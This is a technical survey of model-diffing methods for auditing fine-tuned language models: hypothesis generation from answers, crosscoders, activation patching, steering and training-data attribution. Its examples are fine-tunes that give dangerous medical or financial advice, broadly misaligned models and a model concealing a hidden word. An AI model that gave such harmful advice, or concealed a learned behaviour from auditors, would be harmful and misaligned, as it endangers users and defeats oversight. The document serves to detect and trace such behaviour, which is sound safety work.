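This work is worthwhile only if it reveals something that simpler methods don't. Kempf and colleagues compared two methods that need only the two versions' answers. In their own, simpler method, a language model reads both versions' answers to 1,000 prompts, software groups similar observations, and the language model summarises each group as a hypothesis such as "the updated model gives shorter answers". The other method passes the answers through a separate "reader" model with an SAE attached and looks for latents that are active more often on one version's answers.

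They judged the resulting hypotheses by three criteria:

- **Generalisation.** On 500 new prompts, a language model decides whether the described behaviour appears and which version shows more of it. Frequency is the share of prompts on which it appears, and accuracy is the share of those on which the hypothesis names the right version.
- **Interestingness.** Three language models rate how much the difference would matter to a practitioner if it were real.
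- **Abstraction.** The same three models rate whether the hypothesis describes behaviour or surface details such as punctuation.

Earlier work had combined frequency f and accuracy a into one score, f(2a − 1). A behaviour that appears on a tenth of prompts and always identifies the right version scores 0.1, and so does one that appears on every prompt but is right only 55 per cent of the time. An auditor looking for rare dangerous advice needs to tell these cases apart. In one comparison, the hypothesis that the fine-tuned model gave harmful advice had 100 per cent accuracy and 3.4 per cent frequency.

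The comparisons covered a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that its user is a woman, and two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The two methods scored about the same on accuracy, frequency and interestingness, but the simpler one gave more abstract descriptions of the differences. For Gemini, the simpler method found that the newer version uses tables to organise information, while the SAE method found more pipe and hyphen characters. Both were right, as the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent. Only the simpler method detected that fine-tuning had shortened the Qwen model's answers from an average of 496 tokens to 68.

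The interestingness ratings deserve little weight. Raters gave 2.67 out of 5 to the plain statement that the Qwen model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice, but 4.33 to a hypothesis that the model uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harm.

The SAE in this experiment was attached to the reader model, so neither method used the hidden states of the models being compared. Kempf and colleagues showed that an SAE is not an especially good way to read *text*. They did not compare reading text with using a crosscoder, so their result does not show that internal methods are worse than reading text.

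### What an internal method has to add

A crosscoder needs both models' weights and, in Delta-Crosscoder's case, 200 million tokens of training text. It is worth using only if it finds a change that the models' answers did not show, or provides something the answers can't, such as a direction that an investigator can remove to test whether it causes a behavior. Finding that a model now gives risky financial advice isn't enough, because a language model could find that by comparing a thousand pairs of answers.

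The best reply to Kempf and colleagues comes from their own test on the Gemma model, in which neither method discovered that the fine-tuned model assumed its user was a woman. The model made this assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to bring it out. Even on those 57, the original and fine-tuned models each assumed a female user in fewer than 7 per cent of answers, with no significant difference between them. Text-based methods can't find a difference that doesn't appear in the text, but Kempf and colleagues say that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption.

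Nobody has yet shown this for the Gemma model, but the model that hid the word "gold" is similar and comes from the same earlier study. Delta-Crosscoder found a latent for that model's guessing game, and the texts that most activated the latent were full of references to precious metals and wedding rings. This is encouraging, but Kassem and colleagues included each model's fine-tuning data in the training text where they had it. They tested leaving it out only on the harmful-advice models and the Kansas model, so an auditor without that data might do less well on a hidden word.

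Someone who suspected that a model was making an assumption about gender could find it with better prompts, such as questions about clothes. Internal methods have the advantage when nobody suspects the change. The texts must still activate the concept, but the model does not have to put it into words.

### Checking a candidate concept

In Ciaperoni and colleagues' medical fine-tune, a latent for poisoning and trauma emergencies grew stronger even though the model recommended urgent care less often. To check this odd result, an investigator could start by retraining the dictionary with other random seeds. They would have to match latents across runs by direction and by the texts that activate them. Barez and colleagues list instability across seeds among the known failures of SAEs, and some of Jiralerspong and Bricken's latents did not appear in every run.

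A latent that fails to reappear may have split into several narrower ones, so the investigator should look for a group of latents that together cover the same texts. When Kassem and colleagues enlarged their dictionary from about 20,000 latents to 114,000, they found around six related latents where the smaller dictionary had one or two. Repeating the fine-tuning with other seeds is a separate check, since latents that reappear across dictionaries can still reflect an accident of one fine-tuning run.

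The investigator can next apply Latent Scaling to the placebo, the model fine-tuned on correct medical advice, by fitting the latent to its hidden states and computing β(h_placebo)/β(h_post). If the ratio is near 1, the poisoning latent is about as strong after good advice as after bad, and medical text of any kind may have strengthened it. If both this ratio and the one for the reference model are well below 1, the bad advice better explains the latent's strength.

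The label then needs testing, because a list of the most activating texts shows what the latent responds to but not what it ignores. Minder and colleagues have a language model write a label from examples, then ask it to use the label to separate new activating texts from similar ones that do not activate the latent. This is harder than separating them from random texts, and it exposes labels that are too broad. One latent in Gemma's chat version reached an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?", so it seems to respond to questions about the model's own experience, and "fear" would be a poor label. Another responded to a message expressing dislike of French people but not at all to a question about building a bomb, which rules out "harmful requests" as its label. With the penalty crosscoder, the latents most affected by shrinkage and decoupling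 also did worst on this test.

Useful near misses for the poisoning latent would be a question about storing bleach safely, a news report of a poisoning, and an urgent case without poison. If the latent responds to household chemicals in general, its growth no longer conflicts with the fall in urgent-care advice.

A latent that passes all these checks is a real and correctly labelled difference, but it may still have no effect on the advice. To test for an effect, the investigator should reduce the latent to its old strength in the updated model and measure the urgent-care rate, then do the same with other latents of similar size as a control. As with the persona latents, producing the behaviour by adding the latent to the reference model is weaker evidence. Kassem and colleagues used this method to make even an unmodified model, which had never been trained on the false baking facts, endorse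 one of them.

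## Mechanistic interventions: testing which internal differences matter

The comparisons so far can show that a layer or concept changed along with the behaviour, but not that the change affected the answers. A mechanistic intervention tests whether it did by altering the hidden states while the model runs and measuring the behaviour again. The two main kinds are activation patching and steering.

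### Copying a state from one version to the other

Researchers first used activation patching within a single model, copying a state from its run on one prompt into its run on another. Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, kept the prompt the same and copied between two versions of a model. With a reference model and an updated model, the procedure is:

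1. Run both versions on the same text and record the reference model's hidden state at a chosen layer.
2. When the updated model reaches that layer, replace its state with the recorded one and let its remaining layers continue from there.
3. Add the resulting token to the text and repeat until the answer is complete.
4. Do this for every test prompt and compute the behavioural metric B on the patched answers.

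The recovered fraction is the share of the behavioural shift that the patch undoes:

R = (B_patched − B_post) / (B_pre − B_post).

It is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it restores the reference model's rate. It can also fall below 0 or rise above 1.

A high R could come from the procedure itself, so the investigator also runs controls. Copying states from the updated model into the reference model tests whether they are enough to produce the new behaviour. Patching a layer that should not matter shows what copying alone does. Patching the reference model's states into the placebo shows whether they would raise the metric in any fine-tuned model.

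### Patching the medical fine-tune

Ciaperoni and colleagues ran all of these on their 0.5B model, patching layer 22 because the two versions' hidden states differed most there. They again measured the share of the 93 urgent scenarios in which the model recommends urgent care.

| Patch | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Reference state into updated model, layer 22 | 10.8% | 22.6% |
| Updated state into reference model, layer 22 | 29.0% | 10.8% |
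| Reference state into updated model, layer 3 | 10.8% | 7.5% |
| Reference state into placebo, layer 22 | 36.6% | 28.0% |

These rates correspond to 27 scenarios for the reference model, 10 for the updated model and 21 for the patched one, so

R = (21 − 10) / (27 − 10) = 11/17 ≈ 0.65.

The patch recovered about 65 per cent of the loss, and the reverse patch reproduced all of it. The forward result is more convincing, because damage is unlikely to make a model give better advice, whereas a reverse patch that merely damaged the reference model would also lower its rate. There is some evidence that the reverse patch did more than damage the reference model, since it raised the average similarity between that model's answers and the updated model's from 0.72 to 0.79 on a measure that compares the meaning of whole texts.

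The 65 per cent figure is very imprecise. The 95 per cent interval for the 11.8-point rise runs from 2.2 to 20.4 points. Dividing those limits by the 18.3-point fall gives a recovered fraction, R, of 12 to 111 per cent, and this treats the fall as exactly known. Recomputing R in every bootstrap draw would give a better interval. Repeating the fine-tuning with three seeds gave patched rates between 22.6 and 23.7 per cent, which puts R between 65 and 74 per cent however the seeds are paired. The result is therefore unlikely to be an accident of training, but all three seeds used the same 93 scenarios.

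R also compares only totals. The patched model could recommend urgent care in 21 scenarios without restoring the advice that the update removed, if many of the 21 were scenarios in which the reference model had never recommended urgent care. Comparing the answers scenario by scenario would show whether this happened.

The controls rule out less than the group's sample report suggests. Patching layer 3 barely changed the answers, which shows that copying states does not by itself produce urgent-care advice. But the two versions' early layers are nearly the same, so copying states between them could hardly have changed anything. A stricter control would patch other late layers, where the versions also differ.

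Ciaperoni and colleagues take the placebo result as confirmation that the effect is specific to the harmful update. It does show that the reference model's states don't raise the rate in every fine-tuned model, but the patched placebo's rate of 28.0 per cent is very close to the reference model's 29.0. The simplest reading is that the patch pulls any model's answers towards the reference model's, raising the updated model's low rate and lowering the placebo's higher one. Even this is uncertain, because the placebo's fall is not statistically significant (the interval runs from −20.4 to 2.2 points). Copying the placebo's states into the updated model would be more informative. Both models have been through medical fine-tuning, so their states would differ mainly because of the quality of the advice.

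### How far a late patch narrows the search

A successful patch at layer 22 does not mean that changes to layer 22 caused the new behaviour. Suppose fine-tuning changed only the weights of layer 5. The reference model's state at layer 22 was computed using the original layer 5, so copying it into the updated model would restore the old behaviour completely, even though layer 22's weights are identical in both versions.

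If the patch covers every token, the patched model amounts to the first 22 layers of the reference model followed by the last two layers of the updated one. The reverse patch creates the opposite hybrid. The four urgent-care rates then fit into one table:

| | Last two layers from reference model | Last two layers from updated model |
|---|---|---|
| First 22 layers from reference model | 29.0% | 22.6% |
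| First 22 layers from updated model | 10.8% | 10.8% |

Changes somewhere in the first 22 layers are enough to cause the whole fall. Updating the last two layers lowers the score by about six points when the earlier layers are original, but that is a difference of six scenarios and could be chance. It lowers the score no further when the earlier layers are already updated. The layer 3 patch shows that restoring the first three layers alone recovers nothing, so the recovery depends on restoring something in layers 4 to 22, which is still 19 of the model's 24 layers.

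This reading depends on which tokens were patched. According to the February version, the reference model processes the prompt and everything generated so far at each step, and its recomputed state goes into the updated model. Neither that description nor the sample report specifies whether the software replaces the states of all those tokens or only that of the last one. If it replaces only the last, layers 23 and 24 can still use the updated model's states for the earlier tokens, which may account for some of the missing 35 per cent.

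Patching each layer in turn would narrow the search. With LoRA fine-tuning, R is normally 0 before the first layer, because both versions have the same token embeddings. R is always 1 after the last layer. A high R at layer 22 of 24 is therefore much less surprising than the same value at layer 10, and the useful information is the depth at which R rises.

An investigator can also swap weights instead of hidden states. LoRA computes with W + UV, so switching off UV in one layer restores that layer's original weights and leaves the rest of the update in place. If the rate recovers, the update to that layer was necessary for the shift, a conclusion that patching a whole hidden state cannot support.

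### Patching single components: entity tracking

Prakash and colleagues patched individual attention heads, the components that copy information from one token's position to another's. Each layer contains several. The task was to track which object is in which box. A prompt lists seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q ...") and ends with "Box F contains the", so the next word should be "apple".

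The study compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions. Vicuna was trained on user conversations, Goat on arithmetic with LoRA, and FLoat on the same arithmetic with full fine-tuning. Training on arithmetic improved box tracking, so the comparison is a good test of how an update can change a behaviour it didn't target.

To find the circuit that does this in Llama, the researchers replaced the signals between heads with signals from scrambled prompts and looked for the paths where this most reduced the probability of the right answer. They found 72 heads in four groups. The first three groups compute the right object's position in the list and pass it on. The last group, the "value fetchers", retrieves the object at that position. The researchers then ran the same 72 heads in every model, replacing the output of every other head with its average.

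| Model | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy with Llama's 72 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 |

The same heads also do the same jobs in all four models. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism without replacing it, and point out that the old circuit retains at least 88 per cent of each fine-tuned model's accuracy. That percentage overstates how much of the improvement the old circuit explains, because most of the accuracy was there before fine-tuning. The old circuit accounts for 7 of the 16 points that Goat gained (44 per cent) and 6 of the points that FLoat gained (38 per cent). The rest of the gain depends on other heads. The researchers also searched for circuits directly in Goat and FLoat, and found about 175 heads in each, including most of the original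 ones.

The researchers used cross-model patching to find which step had improved. Copying the value fetchers' outputs from Goat or FLoat into Llama raised Llama's accuracy to the fine-tuned model's level. Copying the outputs of the heads that pass on the position also raised it, but by less. The patching could have failed, because fine-tuning might have moved the information into directions that Llama's later layers don't use.

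The value fetchers' result has the same weakness as the patch at layer 22. These heads come last in the circuit and their output is largely the answer itself, so copying it from a model that locates the apple correctly will improve performance even if all the improvement happened earlier in the model. The gain from the position heads suggests that some of it did. Prakash and colleagues studied only one task and three fine-tuned models, and they leave open how typical their finding is.

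### Circuits before and after fine-tuning

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, suspected that earlier studies had found old mechanisms because those studies used tasks the models could already do. The team instead chose five kinds of mathematical problem that pretrained models do badly on. On addition and subtraction of numbers up to 300, for example, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 18.3 to 79.2 per cent.

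This study compares circuits found separately in each checkpoint and does not copy anything between versions. A circuit here consists of nodes (components such as attention heads) and edges (the connections through which one component's output reaches a later one). Patching every edge separately would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients. They ran the model on a proper prompt and on a corrupted one, in which a plus sign might become a minus, and scored each edge by

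|(e_corr − e_clean) · g|,

where e_clean and e_corr are the signals along the edge in the two runs and g is the gradient of the loss, averaged over five points between them. They kept the 5 per cent of edges with the highest scores.

Relative to their numbers in the first circuit, edges changed two to three times as much as nodes between checkpoints. Most of the edges that appeared or disappeared were in the middle layers. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly rewires the model's components into a new circuit, contrary to Prakash and colleagues.

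The counting method could produce part of this difference. A component with ten edges in the circuit can lose nine of them and still count as an unchanged node, so edge lists will usually be less stable than node lists, even if nothing important has changed. The baseline for comparison is how much the edges differ between two circuits extracted from the *same* checkpoint with different prompts. The pretrained models' circuits are also hard to interpret. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces what the full model does, so the circuit of a model that gets four sums in five wrong largely describes how the model makes mistakes.

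Better evidence that the changed edges matter comes from using them to plan a new round of fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues took the five layers with the most edge changes and gave them larger LoRA matrices. On the sums and differences, this reached 82.7 per cent, compared with 77.5 per cent when five random layers got the larger matrices. The advantage was 10.5 points on number sequences but only half a point on multiplication and division. (Someone has to fine-tune the model once to find the layers, so this is more useful as a test of the analysis than as a way to save computing.)

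The two studies can be reconciled because their models started with different abilities. Llama could already track boxes fairly well before arithmetic training improved it, while Wang and colleagues' models could do little arithmetic before training. The medical update is probably closer to the Llama case, since the reference model already failed to recommend urgent care in 66 of the 93 scenarios, but nobody has traced the circuit.

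### Backup mechanisms and distributed effects

A component can matter even if patching it alone has no effect, because another component may do the same job. *Interpretability in the Wild*, a 2022 study of GPT-2 small, examined attention heads that copy a name into the answer. When the researchers disabled these heads, others that had contributed little took over much of the copying.

Suppose urgent-care advice depends on two pathways and the update broke both. The table shows, for an idealised case, how much of the shift an investigator would see from patching one pathway or both.

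| How the pathways combine | Restore one in the updated model | Restore both | Break one in the reference model | Break both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Both are necessary | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the first row, restoring either pathway repairs everything, so the two effects add up to 200 per cent. In the second row, restoring only one pathway makes it look as if neither matters. Running the patches in both directions distinguishes the two cases and shows why the fraction recovered for a single component should not be read as its share of responsibility.

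When Prakash and colleagues reduced their circuit from 90 heads to 72, they measured each head's contribution with some of the other heads switched off, so that backup heads could not hide it by compensating. To find out what the heads do, they trained a mask to select groups of heads that produce a chosen output when patched at the same time.

The bad medical advice itself may depend on many attention heads. *Function vectors as a model diffing tool*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes patching heads between an instruction-tuned model and a version fine-tuned on bad medical advice. According to the post, patching 17 heads repaired the fine-tuned model. This is more informative than copying a whole late state, because every other component still runs on the fine-tuned model's own states. However, the 17 heads' outputs can still carry over changes from earlier layers. The author describes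 the work as exploratory and the numbers as worked examples. The experiments used a single training seed, 30 to 36 medical questions and a language model as judge.

A search that patches one head at a time and keeps only the large effects could miss a group like this. A safer search starts by patching everything in a block of layers, then removes heads from the patch for as long as the recovery holds. The final group still needs testing on new prompts, because a search over hundreds of heads will find some that help by chance.

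### Steering

Patching needs both versions running side by side, because each replacement comes from the reference model's run on the same text. Steering needs only a direction w, which the investigator computes once. At a chosen layer, the software replaces the hidden state h with

h′ = h − αw,

where α sets the strength. If w has length one, α is the distance that the state moves.

Ciaperoni and colleagues steered the updated model at layer 22 with strength α = 15, changing the last token's state at every step of generation. They took the steering vector w from the classifier they had trained to distinguish the two versions' responses.

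The advice became safer in the sample outputs, but the paper apparently gives no urgent-care rate for steering, so we can't calculate a recovered fraction to compare with patching's 65 per cent. The sample report nevertheless recommends steering as one of two possible remedies, which seems premature. The classifier's score can't substitute for the missing rate. Subtracting αw lowers that score by α‖w‖² whatever the prompt, so the classifier will always score steered states as more like the reference model's, even if the advice is just as bad.

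A proper test would measure the urgent-care rate at several values of α, and again with random directions of the same length. Steering pushes every state by the same amount, unlike patching, where the replacement depends on the prompt. The test should therefore also include the 57 prompts in the test set that do not describe emergencies, because a push strong enough to restore the advice about chest pain may also make the model tell people with colds to go to hospital.

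Even a steering direction that works may not be the one through which the update acted. Pushing a car from behind moves it, but this does not reveal why it had stopped. To test whether the update worked through w, an investigator can undo only the part of the change that lies along it:

h′ = h_post − [(h_post − h_pre) · w] w,

with w again of length one. This is a patch confined to one direction. If it recovers nearly as much as replacing the whole state at the same tokens, the change along w was enough to account for most of what the full patch restored. If steering works and this doesn't, w is a useful control that the update mostly left alone.

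### One direction for several misaligned models

Soligo, Turner and two colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether different harmful updates act through the same direction. To keep the update simple enough to study, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with only nine LoRA adapters, each with an inner dimension of 1. The matrices U and V then shrink to a single column u and a single row v, and the adapter adds

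u (v · h)

to what the layer computes. Each adapter can write in only one direction, u, and a single number for each token, v · h, records how strongly it does so. This was still enough to make the model broadly misaligned. Six of the nine adapters contributed to misalignment in general, while two contributed to misalignment only on the subject of the fine-tuning data.

The researchers then extracted a "misalignment direction" from the hidden states of one fine-tuned model and removed it from others. This greatly reduced misaligned behaviour, even in models fine-tuned on different data and with larger LoRA matrices. Because removing the direction worked in other models, it is unlikely to represent only the quirks of one training run, a possibility that the medical steering example leaves open. However, the fine-tuned models all started from the same original and could easily have inherited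 the direction from it, so this result doesn't show whether unrelated models share a similar one.

Updates in practice may be harder to reverse than these experiments suggest. *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces*, another LessWrong post, reports that fine-tuning on one subject changes the activations even for unrelated text. Differences between the two versions' activations on the first few tokens reliably reveal the subject. The post warns that such narrowly trained models may be unrealistic test cases for ordinary training, which uses much more varied data. The medical fine-tune is clearly one of these narrow models. If an update shifts nearly every hidden state in the same way, one fixed vector can undo much of it, but an update that mixes many kinds of example may have no such vector.

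### When the altered state breaks the model

A model's later layers are trained on the states its earlier layers produce. A transplanted or steered state may be unlike any of these, and the model may then repeat itself or write nonsense, as happened when Ciaperoni and colleagues patched layer 15 of Qwen3-4B. Replacing a head's output with its average instead of zero, as Prakash and colleagues did, is meant to reduce this risk, since the average is usually closer to what the next layers normally receive.

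Incoherent answers are especially misleading with a keyword metric. Nonsense contains no recommendation to call an ambulance, so a reverse patch that broke the reference model would score as fully reproducing the harmful shift. Investigators should report how many patched answers are coherent and check whether unrelated abilities, such as answering simple factual questions, survive the patch.

Investigators can also test a patch without generating text. They take two fixed answers to the same prompt, one urging immediate care and one advising the user to wait, and measure how the patch changes the difference between the two log-probabilities. Since the text is the same in every run, an odd early token can't alter the rest of the answer. The measure also detects shifts too small to change the model's answer, which matters when a patch restores only one of several pathways. It doesn't show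 what the patched model would write on its own, so investigators still have to confirm any large effect with the urgent-care rate.

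## Data attribution: which training examples produced the change

Patching and steering can show which internal differences produced the bad advice, but a developer who wants to keep it out of the next version also needs to know which training examples caused it. Data attribution gives each example an influence score, an estimate of how much it contributed to a given behaviour. This method suits the study of change especially well because fine-tuning moves a model from one version to the other in a series of small steps. An investigator can divide the total change among those steps, and then among the examples used in each step.

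### Dividing the change among training steps

Take one answer that the updated model gives, such as advice to relax and wait, and let L(θ) be its loss under the weights θ. The loss is minus the log-probability of the answer, so a fall means that the answer has become more likely. If fine-tuning goes from θ₀ to θ_T in T steps, then

L(θ₀) − L(θ_T) = Σₜ [L(θₜ) − L(θₜ₊₁)].

This is exact, because all the intermediate terms cancel. In plain gradient descent, a step on the training example zₜ with learning rate ηₜ changes the weights to

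θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ ∇ℓ(zₜ, θₜ),

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of that example's own loss. For a small step, the change in L is roughly its gradient times the change in the weights. Substituting this into each term gives

L(θ₀) − L(θ_T) ≈ Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(θₜ) · ∇ℓ(zₜ, θₜ).

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, scores an example by adding up the terms for the steps that used it. A positive score means training on the example made the answer more likely. In practice, investigators compute the gradients at only a few saved checkpoints, because doing so at every step would take too much computation.

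The left-hand side of the formula is easy to measure, so an investigator can check how much of the real change the scores account for. The scores may miss much of it because most fine-tuning uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales each weight's step according to its recent gradients, so the weights follow a different path from the one in the formula.

### Long gradients and aligned gradients

Suppose a model has only two weights, the test answer's gradient is (1, 2), and two training examples have the gradients A = (10, 0) and B = (1, 2). The dot products with the test gradient are

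A: 1 × 10 + 2 × 0 = 10

B: 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5,

so A ranks first. With a learning rate of 0.01, a step on A lowers the test loss by about 0.10 and a step on B by about 0.05. The cosine divides each dot product by the lengths of both gradients:

A: 10 / (√5 × 10) ≈ 0.45

B: 5 / (√5 × √5) = 1.0.

Now B ranks first, because it pushes the weights in exactly the direction that makes the test answer more likely. A had the larger effect only because its gradient is more than four times as long.

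If training took plain gradient steps, the dot product correctly describes what those steps did. But an example with a very long gradient, perhaps because its text is garbled, can rank near the top for many unrelated answers. The cosine avoids this problem, and it also gives the right order when training rescales every step to the same length, as some forms of gradient clipping nearly do. With steps of equal length, B would lower the test loss 2.24 times as much as A.

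### Influence functions and curvature

Influence functions, a statistical tool from the 1970s that Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017, estimate how the finished model would differ if one example had carried slightly more or less weight. The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, where the gradients of all the examples cancel out. Giving the example z an extra weight w moves the minimum by some small amount δ. At the new minimum the gradients must cancel again, so

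Hδ + w∇ℓ(z) = 0, and therefore δ = −wH⁻¹∇ℓ(z).

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the training loss, which records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If φ measures the behaviour of interest, its rate of change is

dφ/dw = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

When φ is the loss on the harmful answer, a negative value means the example makes that answer more likely. Without H⁻¹, the formula is TracIn's dot product at a single checkpoint, apart from the sign and the learning rate. H⁻¹ enlarges an example's effect in directions where the loss is flat and shrinks it in directions where the loss curves sharply, since moving the weights there would quickly raise the loss on the other examples.

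A LoRA update with a million trainable weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so researchers approximate it. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and builds its curvature from much smaller matrices. DataInf, which Kwon and colleagues proposed in 2023 with LoRA in mind, first replaces each layer's Hessian with an average over the training gradients g₁ to gₙ, plus a small multiple λ of the identity matrix. It then averages the inverses instead of inverting the average:

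[λI + (1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ]⁻¹ ≈ (1/n) Σ [λI + gᵢgᵢᵀ]⁻¹.

Each inverse on the right has a simple closed form, (1/λ)[I − gᵢgᵢᵀ/(λ + ‖gᵢ‖²)], so there is no need to store or invert a large matrix. The approximation is less accurate for layers with more weights, which is why it suits LoRA's thin matrices.

If A and B are the only training examples and λ = 1, the scores are as follows, where a positive score means support for the test answer.

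| Score | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 10 | 5 | A |
| Cosine | 0.45 | 1.00 | B |
| Influence, inverting the average | 0.07 | 1.34 | B |
| Influence, DataInf | 0.88 | 2.42 | B |

The loss curves sharply along A's gradient because that gradient is long, so the exact inverse reduces A's influence to a twentieth of B's. DataInf also ranks B above A, but gives A more than a third of B's influence.

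All of these scores are estimates. The influence formula mainly assumes that the model is near a minimum of the training loss, but developers often fine-tune in a single pass through the data, which may not bring the model that close.

### Similar text, similar gradients and the effect of removal

Ciaperoni and colleagues used two methods to trace one of their medical model's answers, which recommended relaxing and seeing a doctor only if the symptoms persisted. In the first, they converted the prompt and answer, along with every pair in the fine-tuning data, into vectors that represent the text's meaning, and retrieved the closest pairs. The closest was the one about chest pressure spreading to the jaw, which advised waiting a few more days.

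This shows that the data contain similar advice, but not that the model learned its answer from that advice. The second method, Grad-Cosine, computes the gradient of the observed answer's loss with respect to the LoRA weights, then ranks the training examples by the cosine similarity between their gradients and this one. The top example describes shortness of breath and jaw discomfort as possible signs of a heart attack, then attributes them to anxiety or muscle strain and recommends relaxing. Most of the other examples in the top ten also give advice that would delay care, in a range of emergencies.

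The result is plausible but hard to judge without a baseline. The fine-tuning set was designed to play down symptoms, so ten examples drawn at random might show much the same pattern. The agreement between the two methods is also weaker confirmation than it looks, because gradients respond to wording too. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a simple keyword search matched or beat influence methods at finding the source of a fact.

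Neither method shows how the model would have behaved without the examples. Suppose a thousand examples all teach the model to recommend waiting. Each has a gradient that points towards the harmful answer and can get a high score, but removing any one of them changes nothing, because the other 999 remain. Ciaperoni and colleagues suggest curating the fine-tuning data as a remedy, but they did not remove any examples and retrain the model, so they did not measure how much this would help.

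### Removing examples and retraining

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) ran that test on emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on three sets of 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe advice about cars, careers or education. A language model then graded ten answers to each of 44 questions, most of which were on other subjects. Grades ran from 0 to 9, and any answer graded below 3 counted as misaligned.

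Computing influence required a single gradient to represent "misaligned behaviour". The researchers took the model's own answers to the test questions and weighted each answer's gradient by its grade minus the average grade for that question. Aligned and misaligned answers therefore have weights of opposite sign, and anything they share, such as being in English, largely cancels out.

They then removed a fifth of the data and retrained from scratch, 12 times for each condition, with different random seeds and orderings. As a rival to the influence scores, they used WildGuard, a classifier that reads a question and answer and estimates how harmful they are. It needs only the text, not the model. WildGuard labelled all of the examples as unsafe, but its underlying probabilities still gave a ranking. With the career advice, the misalignment rates were roughly these:

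| Examples removed | Chosen by influence score | Chosen by WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 45% |
| Highest-scoring fifth | 40% | No significant change |
| Lowest-scoring fifth | Almost 55% | 47% |

Removing a random fifth barely changed the rate, so the influence scores identify examples that matter more. The scores also help distinguish examples between the extremes. When Paulo and colleagues sorted the data into ten groups by score and trained on one group at a time, the top group produced about 20 points more misalignment than a random tenth of the data, and the bottom group about 20 points less. WildGuard's scores produced a similar gradation, but the differences between groups were mostly smaller.

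The harmfulness score did better on a mixture of good and bad advice, where selecting examples by it changed the misalignment rate about as much as selecting them by influence score. It separated the two kinds of advice almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 against 0.917 for the influence scores, but removing the examples with the highest influence scores still reduced misalignment slightly more. A developer who suspects that a good dataset contains some bad data can therefore start with a classifier, which takes much less compute. The influence scores are worth the extra compute mainly when all the suspect data look bad.

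Removing the worst fifth of the examples still leaves the model unusable, since it gives misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time. The data are highly redundant. Training on a random 5 per cent of the examples produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of them, and even training on the least influential 5 per cent produced misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time.

The scores partly measure how well an example teaches bad career advice. Models trained only on the least influential fifth gave bad career advice a little under 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 95 per cent for models trained on the full data. Some of the published examples also suggest this. One of the most influential tells a returning worker to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential recommends a beginners' course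 to an engineer with 14 years' experience. When a language model rated the examples on several qualities, influence correlated moderately with how wrong and how overconfident the advice was. But choosing data by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence, and Paulo and colleagues say they cannot convincingly explain what makes an example influential.

The same test would be hard to run on the small medical model with its existing metric. If removing the most influential fifth changed the urgent-care rate by five points, that would be about five of the 93 scenarios. The interval for the much larger effect of patching was 18 points wide. The investigator would need more scenarios, or a finer measure such as the difference in log-probability between a fixed good answer and a fixed bad one.

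### Attribution to a concept

A model's answer contains much besides the behaviour being investigated. Kowal and colleagues give the example of a fine-tuned model that, when asked about revenge, recommends buying a weapon but also mentions identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. When they grouped the training data by topic, ordinary influence functions traced this answer to groups about legal terms, tax relief and food.

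Their alternative, Concept Influence, replaces the answer's loss with the strength of a concept in the hidden state. If v is the concept's direction, such as a persona vector for evil, and a(x) is the hidden state at the chosen layer, the score uses the gradient of v · a(x) in place of ∇φ. For the revenge answer, the top groups then concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. (This is one answer, chosen as an illustration.)

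The method costs as much as ordinary influence functions, so Kowal and colleagues also simplify it. They drop the curvature term and then the terms that describe how each text's hidden state depends on the weights. This leaves, apart from the sign,

v · ∇ₐℓ(z),

which measures how far the training example pushes the hidden state along v. They connect this to Projection Difference, a score from the work on persona vectors,

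v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)],

where y is the answer in the training data and y′ is the answer the model would give anyway. Leaving out y′ gives the simplest version, Vector Filter, which is just v · a(x, y). The connection is loose, because several terms disappear without any argument that they are small, so the simple scores have to prove themselves in experiments.

On 1,000 examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, not counting the time to compute the curvature, while Projection Difference took 142 seconds and Vector Filter took 57. To compare accuracy, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets in which half the examples were harmless and the rest contained misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in mathematics. They removed the examples that each method ranked highest, retrained the model, and had a language model rate how evil its answers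 were. Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. The two faster methods beat ordinary influence functions on the opinions and the medical advice, which resemble the test questions. They were less reliable on the mathematical mistakes, and Vector Filter sometimes failed to identify the harmful examples at all.

These datasets mix good and bad examples, like the one on which WildGuard did well, so the results don't show how the methods would rank examples that are all harmful.

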